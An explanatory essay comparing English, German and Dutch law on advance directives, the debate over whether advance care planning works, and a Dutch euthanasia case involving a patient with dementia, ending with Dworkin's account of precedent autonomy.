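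*Re PW (Jehovah's Witness: Validity of Advance Decision)* (Poole, 2021) concerned an 80-year-old woman who had not clearly abandoned her faith or her refusal of blood. Mrs W had Alzheimer's disease and was severely anaemic after bleeding from a stomach tumour. With a transfusion and treatment, she might live for another five to ten years. In a 2001 document, she had refused blood "under any and all circumstances", even if her life was in danger. The hospital found the document on 17 September 2021 and applied to the court that evening. Poole heard the case by telephone from 11.45 p.m. until 3.25 a.m.

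Mrs W had given a geriatrician two opposite answers about a transfusion that afternoon. When he explained that it could save her life, she said she would have it if the blood was "clean", meaning free from disease. Half an hour later she refused, repeated that she would die, and said that she had made her peace with Jehovah. The geriatrician first wrote that she probably had capacity to refuse. On reflection he decided that she did not, and that she had been reciting a formula when she refused but had put some thought into her earlier answer.

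Poole found that she lacked capacity, that her 2001 refusal was no longer valid, and that a transfusion was in her best interests. The result is troubling because she had refused blood in three of the four conversations that doctors reported to him. A phrase that sounds formulaic to a doctor may also be how a lifelong believer talks. But the judge had little evidence and only a few hours, and wrongly withholding the transfusion could have killed her that night.

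The third case concerned a 90-year-old woman with dementia in a Welsh nursing home. District Judge Keller's ruling of 3 November 2025 is unpublished, and the details come from notes by Kitzinger (2025), who watched the hearing. In August 2023 the woman had signed a refusal of any treatment that required going into hospital, even if her life was at risk. A nurse working with a hospice charity had drafted it after talking to her at home.

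Her daughter described that visit very differently to the court. She said her mother was agitated, wanted the nurse to leave, and would not have the document read back to her. When the daughter asked what should happen if her mother had a stroke, her mother told her to do whatever she thought right. In April 2025 the mother let her daughter persuade her to go to hospital, and she later said such decisions would be up to the nurses.

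Keller held that the refusal was invalid because the woman had repeatedly acted against it. Her lawyer had offered two further grounds. He argued that the document could not cover life-sustaining treatment because the neighbour who signed as a witness had not been present. For other hospital treatment, he relied on section 25(4)(c). She had signed believing that she was dying of cancer, but no cancer was found, and she was now chatting and singing with the staff.

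The argument from unforeseen circumstances is plausible but incomplete. The woman may well have refused hospital because she thought she was dying, but she had also written that she was 88 and would take her chances, which suggests that she disliked hospitals whatever was wrong with her. Nobody at the hearing argued for upholding the document, and the charity later complained that it had not been invited to explain its practice. The ruling does not bind other courts because it was made by a district judge.

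### Whether later conduct can undo a directive

In both *Re PW* and the Welsh case, the court relied on what the patient said or did when she may no longer have had capacity. Judges and lawyers disagree about whether courts should do this.

In *Re PW*, Poole relied on the wording of section 25(2). A person must have capacity to withdraw a refusal or to appoint an attorney who can override it, but not to do "anything else" clearly inconsistent with it. He therefore counted both words and actions, whether before or after the loss of capacity. He said the inconsistency must be clear and courts should not strain to find it, but added that wavering may itself show that a decision is no longer "fixed".

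Poole returned to the point in the Gardner case. Gardner sometimes smiled when visitors came, but he could not think about his directive at all, so his smiles could not count against it. Another patient might lack capacity and still be able to say that she no longer wanted to be bound by her directive. Poole thought it would be "troubling" to disregard her entirely, and no party disagreed.

Ruck Keene sets out the opposing view. Section 25(2)(c) could be read to apply only to people who behaved as if they had withdrawn a refusal while they were still able to withdraw it. A refusal is meant to stand in for the patient's decision once she has lost capacity, and it offers little protection if her confused remarks can cancel it. This reading gives doctors a clear rule, but it might require them to withhold treatment from someone who is begging for it. Mr Justice Keehan took a middle position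 in *Re QQ* (2016), saying that a patient's recent and fleeting willingness to accept treatment would not have undone her refusal, though he did not need to decide the point.

An author cannot avoid the problem by telling doctors to ignore what she says later. In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), a woman with severe anorexia had included such a clause, and Mr Justice Peter Jackson indicated that it would have no effect. Kitzinger, who has her own advance refusal of treatment, finds this alarming because she wants her present decisions to prevail over whatever she may want after losing capacity.

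A reader of Kitzinger's account described a more ordinary danger: the reader's mother, who had dementia, agreed to go to hospital although her directive refused it. She changed her answer immediately when her daughter reminded her of what she had written. People often become more compliant as they grow dependent on others, so agreeing to a doctor's suggestion is weak evidence of a change of mind. Repeated, unprompted requests for treatment are much stronger evidence. The word "clearly" leaves judges room to draw this distinction, but the Welsh ruling shows that they might not draw it.

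A lawyer could also use section 25(4)(c) to argue for the same result, on the ground that the author never anticipated feeling differently and would have decided otherwise if she had. Ruck Keene warns that this comes "perilously close to replacing P's autonomy with paternalism", where P is the patient. The argument would also make a directive weakest for someone who wrote it because she feared that dementia would change her.

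### How specific a German directive must be

German law relies more on the directive's wording. Under the Civil Code, a written directive binds doctors directly if its decisions fit the patient's current life and treatment situation. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has ruled on how precise those decisions must be.

Its ruling of 6 July 2016 concerned a woman who had suffered a stroke and was fed through a tube. She had asked for no "life-prolonging measures" if, among other situations, an illness or accident left her with severe permanent brain damage. Her three daughters disagreed about what this meant. Two thought that she would have wanted the feeding to stop. The third, who held her power of attorney, thought that she would not, as did the family doctor.

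The court held that a refusal of life-prolonging measures, with no further detail, is not specific enough to be binding. Almost any treatment can prolong life, from a ventilator to antibiotics, so the phrase does not show which treatments the patient had considered. An author can make the refusal specific by naming treatments or by describing the illness or situation she has in mind. The description "severe permanent brain damage" was too vague because it covers people with very different disabilities.

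The judges said that an author does not have to predict her own medical history or future advances in medicine, as long as she states what she does and does not want in a particular situation.

Some lawyers and patients feared that the ruling had made ordinary directives worthless. On 8 February 2017 the court was less strict in the case of a woman who had been in a vegetative state since 2008. In 1998 she too had refused life-prolonging measures in general terms, but one of her conditions was that she had no prospect of regaining consciousness. Her son wanted the tube feeding to end and her husband did not. The court held that a clear description of the medical situation can make up for a loose description of the treatment, and told the lower court to reconsider whether her directive described the situation she was in.

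The lower court obtained an expert's opinion that the patient would not regain consciousness, and found that her directive applied. The Federal Court of Justice upheld this decision on 14 November 2018. Because she had made the choice herself, nobody needed a court's approval to carry it out.

The three rulings are consistent. Doctors can establish with reasonable confidence whether a patient will regain consciousness, but if a directive refers only to "severe" brain damage, they must decide how severe the damage has to be. Gardner's living will would probably have passed the German test, since he named tube feeding and explained "bad brain damage" in terms of full-time care. The page signed by the woman with pneumonia probably would not have passed, because she named neither a machine nor an illness.

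### What each system does with doubt

If a directive fails the German test, the patient's attorney or court-appointed guardian must work out her presumed wishes from what she wrote, including the directive, and from what she said and believed. If this does not establish a wish to stop treatment, protecting life comes first.

English courts reach a similar result by asking what is in the patient's best interests. In *Re D* (2012), a man had written to his sister-in-law before an operation, refusing invasive treatment that would only extend a life of much reduced quality. No one had witnessed the letter, so it could not bind his doctors. When he was left in a permanent vegetative state, the judge, Peter Jackson, still authorised them to withdraw treatment, giving "very great weight" to what he had written. Heywood cautions that the letter may not have decided the outcome, because the man had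 no hope of recovery anyway.

German judges first ask whether the directive's author decided anything definite, whereas English judges are fairly relaxed about wording. In *X Primary Care Trust v XB* (2012), a man with motor neurone disease had refused "non-invasive" ventilation, although he was on the invasive kind. His form also had an expiry date, which fell a day after the hearing. Mrs Justice Theis found that a professional had entered the date without consulting him, and she upheld the refusal.

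English courts have been stricter about the author's mental capacity. In the anorexia case, the woman had taken legal advice and signed before witnesses. Peter Jackson still held that she had lacked capacity, partly because nobody had formally assessed it, and said that courts should not uphold a refusal of life-sustaining treatment on doubtful evidence of capacity. Heywood concludes that the old preference for preserving life survives in how courts judge capacity. Ruck Keene accepts that serious doubts can shift the burden of proof, but argues that the standard should remain the ordinary balance of probabilities, and that discomfort with a patient's choice is not evidence that she lacks capacity.

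Under all these rules, doctors would put a patient like the woman with pneumonia on a ventilator, at least at first. This protects her well if she would have accepted a week of treatment, but badly if she would not. Section 26(5) sets no limit on how long treatment can continue while a refusal is disputed. Gardner received tube feeding for another ten months after the hospital received the document in which he had refused it.

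## Advance care planning as a replacement for the form

Carl Gardner wrote careful instructions but did not give them to his doctor, and his fiancée said she had not known about them. Many clinicians who lost faith in living wills concluded that the useful part of making one was the conversation, which Gardner seems not to have had. *Advance care planning* is an ongoing series of conversations about a person's values, goals and future care, which may or may not produce a document.

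After the Patient Self-Determination Act, clinicians and researchers understood advance care planning mainly as completing a legal form, according to the narrative review *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field*. In 2010 some researchers called for a wider definition. In 2017 an international panel of more than 50 experts described planning as a process that helps adults "at any age or stage of health" understand and share their values, goals and preferences.

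### From choosing treatments to preparing for decisions

Two American doctors, Sudore and Fried (2010), stated the new aim most clearly in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning*. They called the traditional objective, getting patients to make treatment decisions in advance, "fundamentally flawed". One of their examples is a patient with lung cancer who has refused a ventilator. If she then has an attack of heart failure that a short time on a ventilator could relieve, somebody has to reconsider her refusal. Surrogates also face questions that few directives mention, such as whether to send a parent with dementia back to hospital for another course of intravenous antibiotics.

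Sudore and Fried proposed that planning should instead prepare patients and surrogates to make the best possible decisions with clinicians when the time comes. A directive is then one piece of information to weigh alongside the medical facts, the caregivers' needs and any change in the patient's goals.

The preparation has three steps, which a doctor can spread over several appointments. The patient first chooses a surrogate and confirms that this person is willing. Next, the doctor asks about serious illness that the patient has lived through or watched in others, what she would hope for and fear in the same position, and whether she would consider any condition worse than death. These questions concern outcomes because patients care more about how they will end up than about which treatments they receive. The doctor asks again as her health changes. After a hospital stay, for instance,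 the doctor might ask whether she would go through it again.

The last step is to agree how much leeway the surrogate has. The doctor asks what should happen if the medical advice differs from what the patient said she wanted, or if her family can't manage to care for her at home. Surrogates who have to break a promise to let the patient die at home often feel guilty, and having her permission beforehand may spare them some of that guilt. The doctor also asks which decisions, if any, the patient would never want her surrogate to change.

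Leeway deals with unforeseen situations more directly than any drafting technique, because it lets someone who knows the facts depart from the instruction, but the patient gives up some control. Sudore and Fried accept that surrogates will consider their own hopes and needs, and think decisions may be better for it, while Fagerlin and Schneider treated the same tendency as a source of error. A woman who trusts her daughter may not mind, but one who signed a living will because she did not trust her relatives would mind very much. For her, the most important question is the one about which decisions nobody may change.

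### What happens in a facilitated conversation

The best-known planning programme, Respecting Choices, began in La Crosse, Wisconsin. A trained *facilitator*, often a nurse, leads the conversation using a scripted guide. Korfage, Carreras and colleagues (2020), in *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer*, describe a version they adapted for European hospitals. The facilitator asks what the patient understands about her illness, then what her goals, values and beliefs are, and only then what treatment she would want in future. A relative can attend, and at least one did at two-thirds of the first conversations in their trial.

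Patients could also complete a form called My Preferences, during the conversation or later. It had open sections on living well, worries, beliefs and hopes, followed by choices about CPR, the goal of future care and where the patient wanted to spend her last days.

Fagerlin and Schneider cited recordings that James Tulsky and colleagues made in ordinary American clinics, where planning was much more hurried. The median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and doctors spoke for 3.9 of them. The European conversations averaged 93 minutes. It is hard to see how a patient could explain what she fears about illness in under two minutes, though a longer conversation doesn't guarantee that anyone listens.

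A conversation is only part of the programme. An Australian team that adapted it listed five elements: trained facilitators, patient-centred discussion, family involvement, correct filing of documents and systematic education of doctors. The last two are meant to prevent what happened in SUPPORT, where many doctors did not know their patients had directives.

Even the people who run such programmes have changed their minds about what planning is for. Fleuren, Depla and colleagues (2020), in *Underlying goals of advance care planning (ACP)*, report that the Respecting Choices website advertised lower health care costs per person as a benefit until 2018, but two years later stated that cutting costs was not an aim.

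In a literature review, Fleuren and colleagues identified five goals of advance care planning: respecting autonomy, improving care, strengthening relationships, preparing for the end of life and reducing overtreatment. These goals can conflict, as when a patient decides after a long conversation that she wants every available treatment. Planning has then supported her autonomy but has not reduced treatment. Researchers who pursue different goals will measure different outcomes, which partly explains why the results of the two best-known trials of adapted versions of Respecting Choices seem to conflict.

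### Two trials of similar programmes

Detering, Hancock and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care*, randomly assigned 309 inpatients aged 80 or over at a Melbourne hospital to facilitated planning (154 patients) or usual care (155). The planning took a median of 60 minutes over one to three meetings. Within six months 56 patients had died, and the main outcome was whether doctors had known and respected their wishes at the end of life.

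Korfage and colleagues ran the ACTION trial between 2015 and 2018 with 1,117 patients who had advanced lung or colorectal cancer. They randomised hospitals instead of patients so that staff trained in the method would not use it with the control group. Their main outcomes were quality of life, measured by emotional functioning, and symptoms.

| | Melbourne trial | ACTION |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One Australian hospital | 23 hospitals in six European countries |
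| Patients offered planning / usual care | 154 / 155 | 442 / 675 |
| Main outcome | Wishes known and respected among those who died | Emotional functioning and symptoms after 11–12 weeks |
| Result | 86% with planning, 30% without | No significant difference |

Most of the difference in the Melbourne study came from knowing the patients' wishes. Where doctors knew what a patient wanted, they respected it in 33 of 36 cases, so at least 16 of the 19 failures in the control group must have involved patients whose wishes nobody knew. Some of those patients may have received exactly the care they would have chosen, but the researchers had no way to count that as a success. Because the outcome required known wishes, having a facilitator spend an hour asking about them would improve it almost automatically.

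In a smaller Swiss trial, *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, researchers randomly assigned 115 severely ill inpatients to a facilitated planning conversation or an extra consultation with the hospital's social service. Six months later, surrogates or doctors knew the patient's wishes in 62 per cent of cases after facilitated planning and 30 per cent without it. But the patients' wishes were no more likely to be fulfilled, except that 29 per cent received their last care where they had wanted it, compared with 11 per cent without facilitated planning.

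Detering and colleagues also interviewed the relatives of patients who had died. Relatives in the planning group had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression, and 83 per cent were very satisfied with the quality of the death, compared with 48 per cent in the control group. These differences are harder to explain away, although they are based on 56 deaths in one hospital, and the researchers excluded patients who had no family.

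The Melbourne patients' answers also suggest how a long conversation can change an instruction. At enrolment, about three-quarters said they would want life-prolonging treatment. Of the 70 who later completed a written plan, none asked for it unconditionally. Twenty-seven wanted it only if the doctor expected a good outcome, 29 refused it and 14 left the decision to a doctor or surrogate. The facilitators offered more possible answers than the first interviewers, so not all of this was a change of mind. Even so, the 27 conditional instructions took the expected outcome into account, which a flat refusal of ventilators does not, though they left a doctor to decide what counted as good.

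In ACTION, emotional functioning fell slightly in both groups over 11 to 12 weeks, by 1.8 points with planning and 0.8 without, a difference easily explained by chance. The groups also did not differ in symptoms, coping, satisfaction or shared decision-making. Of the patients who answered questions about the planning conversations, two-thirds found the conversations quite or very helpful and 16 per cent found them quite or very distressing. More patients saw palliative care specialists in the planning group (37 per cent) than in the other group (27 per cent).

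More than nine in ten patients were still alive at the main assessment, and those who filled in its questionnaire could presumably still speak for themselves, so a plan for the time after losing capacity would not yet have been needed much. Such plans might also have had little effect later. Of the patients who had a conversation, 37 per cent gave their facilitator a copy of the My Preferences form. A year after patients joined the trial, 10 per cent of the planning group's hospital files contained a directive, compared with 3 per cent of the control group's. Korfage and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the programme as research, separately from the hospitals' normal services.

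Recruitment was another weakness. In planning hospitals, 29 per cent of invited patients joined the trial, compared with 56 per cent in control hospitals, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The low rate in planning hospitals may also mean that many people being treated for advanced cancer do not want a planning conversation.

### The case against advance care planning

A year after ACTION, three prominent palliative care doctors argued in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) that advance care planning had failed. They took its purpose to be ensuring that people who have lost capacity receive *goal-concordant care*, meaning care that matches their own goals and preferences. They cited an overview of 80 systematic reviews, a later review of 62 high-quality articles and five large randomised trials, including ACTION. In their reading,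 none of this evidence linked planning to goal-concordant care. Similarly, in the trial that Wong and Dowling summarised, more documentation did not change hospital use.

Morrison and colleagues explained the failure as a chain of eight steps, all of which must succeed:

1. The patient can say what her goals are and which treatments would serve them in imagined situations.
2. Clinicians can draw this out of her.
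3. Somebody writes it down.
4. When she loses capacity, her directive or surrogate is available and her preferences have not changed.
5. The surrogate decides as she would have decided, using what she said.
6. Clinicians read the documents and bring them into their talks with the surrogate.
7. Clinicians and the surrogate honour her wishes.
8. The health system provides the care that her wishes require.

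If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all eight would succeed only about 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To reach 80 per cent overall, each step would have to succeed more than 97 per cent of the time. Even 90 per cent is too high for the fifth step, because surrogates in the ADVANCE trial predicted patients' choices correctly only about 70 per cent of the time.

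The real steps are probably not independent. A hospital that files directives properly is also likely to train its doctors to read them, which would raise the overall figure. Patients can also receive the right care when a step fails. A dying woman who wants comfort may receive it because her doctors can see that she is dying.

This second point makes any benefit hard to detect. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients would get the care they want without planning. If all the steps in planning succeed for 43 per cent of the other 30 per cent, planning adds about 13 percentage points. A simple trial would need roughly 160 deaths in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. The Melbourne trial had 56 deaths altogether. ACTION had 457 within a year, but its researchers did not measure whether care matched patients' goals.

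Morrison and colleagues rejected the argument that clinicians might as well continue advance care planning because it costs little. They wrote that it takes money and attention from other parts of care, and that patients leave some sessions with serious misconceptions about life support. They also thought that an existing directive could discourage clinicians from talking to the patient. In overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, they wrote, staff based treatment decisions on documents instead of discussions with patients or surrogates.

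The chain treats planning as a way to apply an old preference to a new decision, so it is strongest as an objection to the aim that Sudore and Fried had already rejected. A surrogate with leeway doesn't have to reproduce the patient's earlier choice, so the fifth step matters less. But the newer aim needs its own evidence, and Sudore and Fried said in 2010 that research had yet to establish whether their steps led to better decisions.

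### Whether care that matches a patient's goals can be measured

Rebecca Sudore and Anne Walling published a response to the article with Susan Hickman, a professor of nursing and medicine at Indiana University. Sudore and Hickman later debated Morrison and Arnold on the GeriPal podcast. A main difficulty in the dispute is that researchers have no agreed way to measure goal-concordant care. Korfage and colleagues said it would have been hard to use as their main outcome, partly because it lacked a validated measure.

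*Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care* (Prigerson, Viola and colleagues, 2023) used data on 278 Americans who had died of advanced cancer to check whether their care matched their preferences. Interviewers had asked each patient, a median of 111 days before death, to choose between treatment that extended life but meant more pain and care that relieved pain but meant a shorter life. After each death, the researchers recorded whether the patient had been ventilated, resuscitated, tube-fed, given chemotherapy or treated in intensive care in the last week of life. They counted a match if the patient had chosen comfort and received none of these, or had chosen longer life and received at least one.

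By this measure, 87 per cent of patients who had talked to a doctor about end-of-life care, appointed a proxy and obtained a do-not-resuscitate order received matching care, compared with 64 per cent of those who had done none of these. When the researchers instead used a week or more of hospice care as the sign of comfort care, the figures for the same patients were 67 and 56 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant.

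Both definitions are crude. The researchers left out thirty-three other patients because they had refused to choose between the two options. A patient who chose comfort and then spent a day in intensive care with a treatable infection would count as a mismatch even if she had gladly agreed to the treatment, and so would a patient who changed her mind during those 111 days. Sudore and Fried want planning to allow such revisions of earlier wishes, but this measure treats them as failures.

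Among patients in the study who wanted comfort, those who had discussed their care with a doctor were more likely to receive it (88 against 74 per cent). Among those who wanted their lives extended, patients who had planned in any way were no more likely than the rest to receive the care they wanted (30 against 32 per cent). Doctors may have had no life-extending treatment left to offer many of them. But planning may also work mainly by limiting treatment, which would help only patients who want less of it. Prigerson and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, because patients chose whether to plan and only 69 wanted longer life.

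### Benefits to surrogates, and differences between programmes

Sudore told Smith that planning makes patients and surrogates more satisfied with communication and care, and makes decisions less of a burden for surrogates. She thought these might be better outcomes to study than the ones people first hoped for. The experience of bereaved relatives in Melbourne is good evidence for her view, as is a review she co-wrote, which Morrison and colleagues cited. According to van Lummel, Savelkoul and colleagues (2022), in *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning*, most of that review's results for satisfaction with communication and care were positive, but only 10 per cent of its results for goal-concordant care were.

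Arnold did not deny these benefits, but replied that the original argument for planning was that patients would get the care they wanted, and that supporters now needed to argue separately that comforting surrogates was worth the money. This is fair, but they might succeed. Relief from months of guilt or depression is a health benefit, and few treatments for dying patients also help their families.

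Hickman objected to the critics' summary of the research and said their article treated advance directives and advance care planning as the same thing. She and Sudore had also spoken to Geronimo Jimenez, who led the overview of 80 reviews. By their account, he did not think the critics had represented his work fairly. Arnold conceded that he would now express some points with more nuance but stood by the conclusion.

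The trials that Morrison and colleagues grouped together tested very different things. Besides ACTION's long conversations, they included a video for nursing-home residents, a nurse-led programme in primary care and a comparison of the default options printed on directive forms. If a printed default has no effect on goal-concordant care, we learn almost nothing about what a conversation can do. But supporters of advance care planning could use this objection to dismiss any failed programme as not real planning, so they need to specify in advance what a good programme contains and then test it.

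Van Lummel and colleagues thought that earlier programmes had failed partly because they came too soon and left out the doctors who would be treating the patient. Their own programme, in the Netherlands, used the *surprise question*, in which a doctor asks herself whether she would be surprised if the patient died within a year. If not, she invites the patient to a conversation that she and a nurse lead together. The question correctly identifies about 71 per cent of people who die within the year and 74 per cent of those who do not.

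They tried 20 of these conversations. Nearly all the patients thought the benefits outweighed the burdens, as did 69 per cent of the doctors and 60 per cent of the nurses. The study had no control group, so it shows only that hospitals can run such conversations and that patients tend to like them.

### What both sides accept

Everyone in Smith's debate agreed that all seriously ill people should be offered a conversation about their values, goals and preferences. The critics prefer not to call this advance care planning when a real decision is close. Hickman thinks advance care planning and conversations about an imminent decision overlap too much to separate, and Sudore suggested just saying "care planning". The name matters in practice. When Smith asked two doctors finishing their training in geriatrics and palliative care what advance care planning was, they listed forms.

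Patients may not recognise the term "advance care planning". Most participants in *Attitudes to earlier advance care planning*, an interview study in general practice, had never heard of it, and few had discussed the future with a health professional. When the interviewers asked about "planning ahead", people described planning they had already done, mainly about wills, powers of attorney and staying out of care homes rather than medical treatment.

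Both sides also want people to name a surrogate. In I.M. Matters' *Rethinking advance care planning* (2022), Meier, one of the critics, said that most people will lose the ability to make their own decisions during a serious illness and need someone they trust to decide for them. Arnold would have doctors ask every older patient about naming a surrogate at an annual check-up.

Recording a proxy's name is not enough. In Prigerson and colleagues' study, just half of the 31 patients whose only planning was to appoint a proxy received matching care, compared with 64 per cent of those who had done no planning. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that appointing a proxy works by itself. Sudore pointed out that relatives sometimes arrive at an intensive care meeting without knowing that the patient had chosen them.

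Arnold added that most families decide together and still have to share holidays afterwards, so doctors who speak only to the named surrogate put too much pressure on one person. Sharing the decision can also cause problems. Until 2018, Indiana law gave all of a patient's closest relatives an equal say if the patient had not appointed a surrogate. Hickman recalled that up to 20 people could be in the room, and that one estranged relative could prevent a decision.

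The remaining dispute is mostly about how to spend time and money, especially on people who are not yet ill. American health programmes have treated planning as a mark of good care, but Morrison said that the measure in use checks only whether a doctor has billed for a planning discussion. He and Arnold would drop that measure and ask patients whether they felt heard and understood. Sudore would keep it and extend it to recorded conversations, because managers at her hospital system took no interest in planning until it affected their ratings.

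The woman with pneumonia was 65 when she signed her page. Both sides would have advised her to name her daughter as her proxy and tell her daughter she had done so. Sudore would also have wanted someone to ask her what she hoped for and feared, and how far her daughter could depart from her answers. Morrison would have saved the clinician's time for the conversation her daughter is about to have with the doctors.

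## An earlier directive and a patient with dementia

Clinicians sometimes know what a patient with dementia wanted because she wrote it down, but she now seems to want something else. *Precedent autonomy* is the claim that a person's earlier competent decisions keep their authority after she loses capacity. A patient in a coma rarely tests this claim, because she expresses no wishes that could conflict with her directive. But a patient with dementia may laugh, cry, ask for her husband and push a nurse away for years after she can no longer reconsider what she wrote.

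Dutch judges faced an extreme form of this conflict, in which the directive was a written request for death. *Euthanasia*, in which a doctor ends a patient's life at her request, is still a crime in the Netherlands, but since 2002 the law has exempted doctors who report the death and meet six requirements of due care. Above all, the doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. If the patient can no longer express her will, an earlier written request can replace a spoken one. The requirements then apply *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes), but the law does not list the changes. According to *A qualitative focus group study on legal experts' views regarding euthanasia requests*, most doctors have found the phrase ambiguous ever since.

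### Two versions of one request

In April 2016 the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Wijsbek and Nys (2022) give her the pseudonym Mrs Cornel in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*. Her mother had spent her last twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When doctors diagnosed her with the disease in 2012, she signed a euthanasia request and added a handwritten clause about dementia.

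She changed that clause in January 2015, and Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, compares the two versions. In 2012 she had asked to receive euthanasia when she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she asked to receive it when she considered the time right, and ended by saying she trusted that it would happen at her request. In both versions she insisted that she did not want to go into a nursing home for people with dementia.

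The new wording has two plausible readings. She may have wanted a doctor to act once she had to enter a nursing home, whatever state she was in by then. Or she may have kept the decision for herself, in which case nobody else could make it after she lost capacity.

The medical profession's rules may explain the change. In 2012 the Royal Dutch Medical Association said a doctor could not act on a directive unless the patient confirmed it aloud, and Mrs Cornel's geriatrician had told her about this policy. She may have written "at my request" because she believed no doctor would act without a request. Buijsen still regards her reason as a mystery, because no court of appeal reviewed the facts.

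Her statements to other people support the first reading, though not perfectly. In her last year at home she told her family doctor several times that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home. She never asked him to carry it out, and when she told her family that she wanted to die, she always added "but not now". The printed form she had signed also included a clause accepting that a doctor might act on a request she might have changed her mind about. By January 2016 her family doctor judged that she no longer had the capacity to decide about euthanasia.

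### What the doctor saw and did

Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016, when her husband could no longer care for her. He told Arends, who worked there, about the directive. Arends watched Mrs Cornel for a month before deciding to act on it.

Mrs Cornel had been a teacher, and she treated the other residents as her pupils. She gave them tasks, became upset when they ignored her, and hit and bit the staff who intervened. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She did not recognise herself in the mirror, and she cried a lot. Up to twenty times a day, she said that she wanted to die. But she was calm most mornings, and one doctor who saw her thought she seemed cheerful. When Arends asked whether to help her die, Mrs Cornel never said yes. Once she replied that this would be going too far, and at other times that things were not that bad yet.

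Arends gave these answers no weight because she thought Mrs Cornel did not understand her illness or what euthanasia meant. She later said she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had told her not to. Medication had failed to relieve the distress. The family, the treatment team and two independent doctors, one of them a psychiatrist, agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive were met. Arends also relied on guidance that the medical association and two ministries had published a few months earlier. Under that guidance, anxiety, aggression or agitation could contribute to unbearable suffering, and a written request could be enough for a patient who could no longer confirm it.

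On the morning of the euthanasia, Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her, so that she would not panic or resist. The family knew. Forty-five minutes later Mrs Cornel was still half awake, so Arends injected a second dose. As Arends gave the drug that induces a coma, Mrs Cornel half rose, and her family held her back while Arends injected the rest. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed, although Arends's own report to the authorities had described physical resistance.

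### Five rulings on the same facts

In the Netherlands, a regional committee of a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist reviews every reported case of euthanasia. The committee in this case found against Arends, which led to disciplinary proceedings and then to the first criminal prosecution of a doctor under the 2002 law.

| Who ruled | On the written request | On how Arends carried it out | Outcome |
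|---|---|---|---|
| Regional review committee | The two clauses conflicted, so she should have erred on the side of caution | She should have stopped when the patient moved | Requirements not met |
| Regional disciplinary board | Too ambiguous to act on | She should have tried to discuss it with the patient | Reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | Agreed with the regional board | She was at fault only "to a limited extent" | Warning |
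| District Court of The Hague, 2019 | Clear enough in context | She had no duty to ask for confirmation | Acquittal |
| Supreme Court, 2020 | Doctors may interpret such a request | Sedation beforehand can be justified | Acquittal upheld |

All five accepted that she had investigated the case at length. They disagreed mainly about what a doctor should do with an ambiguous sentence when the act cannot be undone. The review committee and the disciplinary boards thought that any real ambiguity ruled out euthanasia. The District Court replied that if Mrs Cornel had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, her directive would have been just an announcement that she would ask later. This argument is weak on its own, since a person might well write a document to warn her family and doctor that a request was coming. What Mrs Cornel had told her family doctor was better evidence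 for the court's view. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, welcome this approach because people writing directives no longer need a lawyer's precision, provided that they keep discussing their wishes with their doctors.

The Procurator General, who advises the Supreme Court, asked it to settle the law. One reason, according to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*, was that the profession's leading view seemed stricter than the statute, which left doctors uncertain. An appeal of this kind clarifies the law without changing the outcome for the people involved. In its judgments of 21 April 2020, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) allowed a doctor to follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia on these terms:

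1. The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia in a situation where advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will. If she has no unbearable physical suffering, it must be clear that she regarded the dementia itself as unbearable.
2. The doctor interprets the request in the light of its wording and of other evidence of what the patient intended.
3. The doctor must not act if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she had in mind.
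4. The patient must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement.
5. The doctor has reason to consult two independent doctors instead of the usual one.
6. The doctor may sedate the patient beforehand if she might behave unpredictably.

The third term gives a patient's later behaviour a limited role. Once she can no longer form a will about euthanasia, saying "no" does not automatically withdraw her request, but it may be evidence that the situation she feared has not arisen. Mrs Cornel answered that things were not that bad yet, which could be such evidence or just a polite reply to a question she did not follow. English judges have gone further and treated a patient's wavering after she lost capacity as a reason to set aside her refusal of treatment.

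Buijsen thinks the judgment was badly argued. The judges relied on parliamentary papers from twenty years earlier. They did not mention the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a state that allows euthanasia to protect people who cannot choose it freely and with full understanding. He also points out that the statute's phrase "no longer capable of expressing her will", taken literally, describes only a patient in a deep coma. He accepts that the court may have reached the best interpretation, but says it did not show that it had.

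### Why Dworkin would honour the earlier decision

A court can rule on what Dutch law allows without explaining why a woman's view in 2015 should govern what happens to her in 2016. The best-known philosophical defence of precedent autonomy is in the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. *Critical interests* are interests in living the kind of life one thinks good, for example by being a loyal friend or finishing a difficult piece of work. People often give up some pleasure for their critical interests.

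Dworkin thought that respecting someone's autonomy means letting her shape her life by her own values. A person with severe dementia can no longer do this, so he denied that her present wishes have the same claim to respect. He held that she still has her critical interests because she never gave them up while she could, and that they should take priority if they conflict with her experiential interests.

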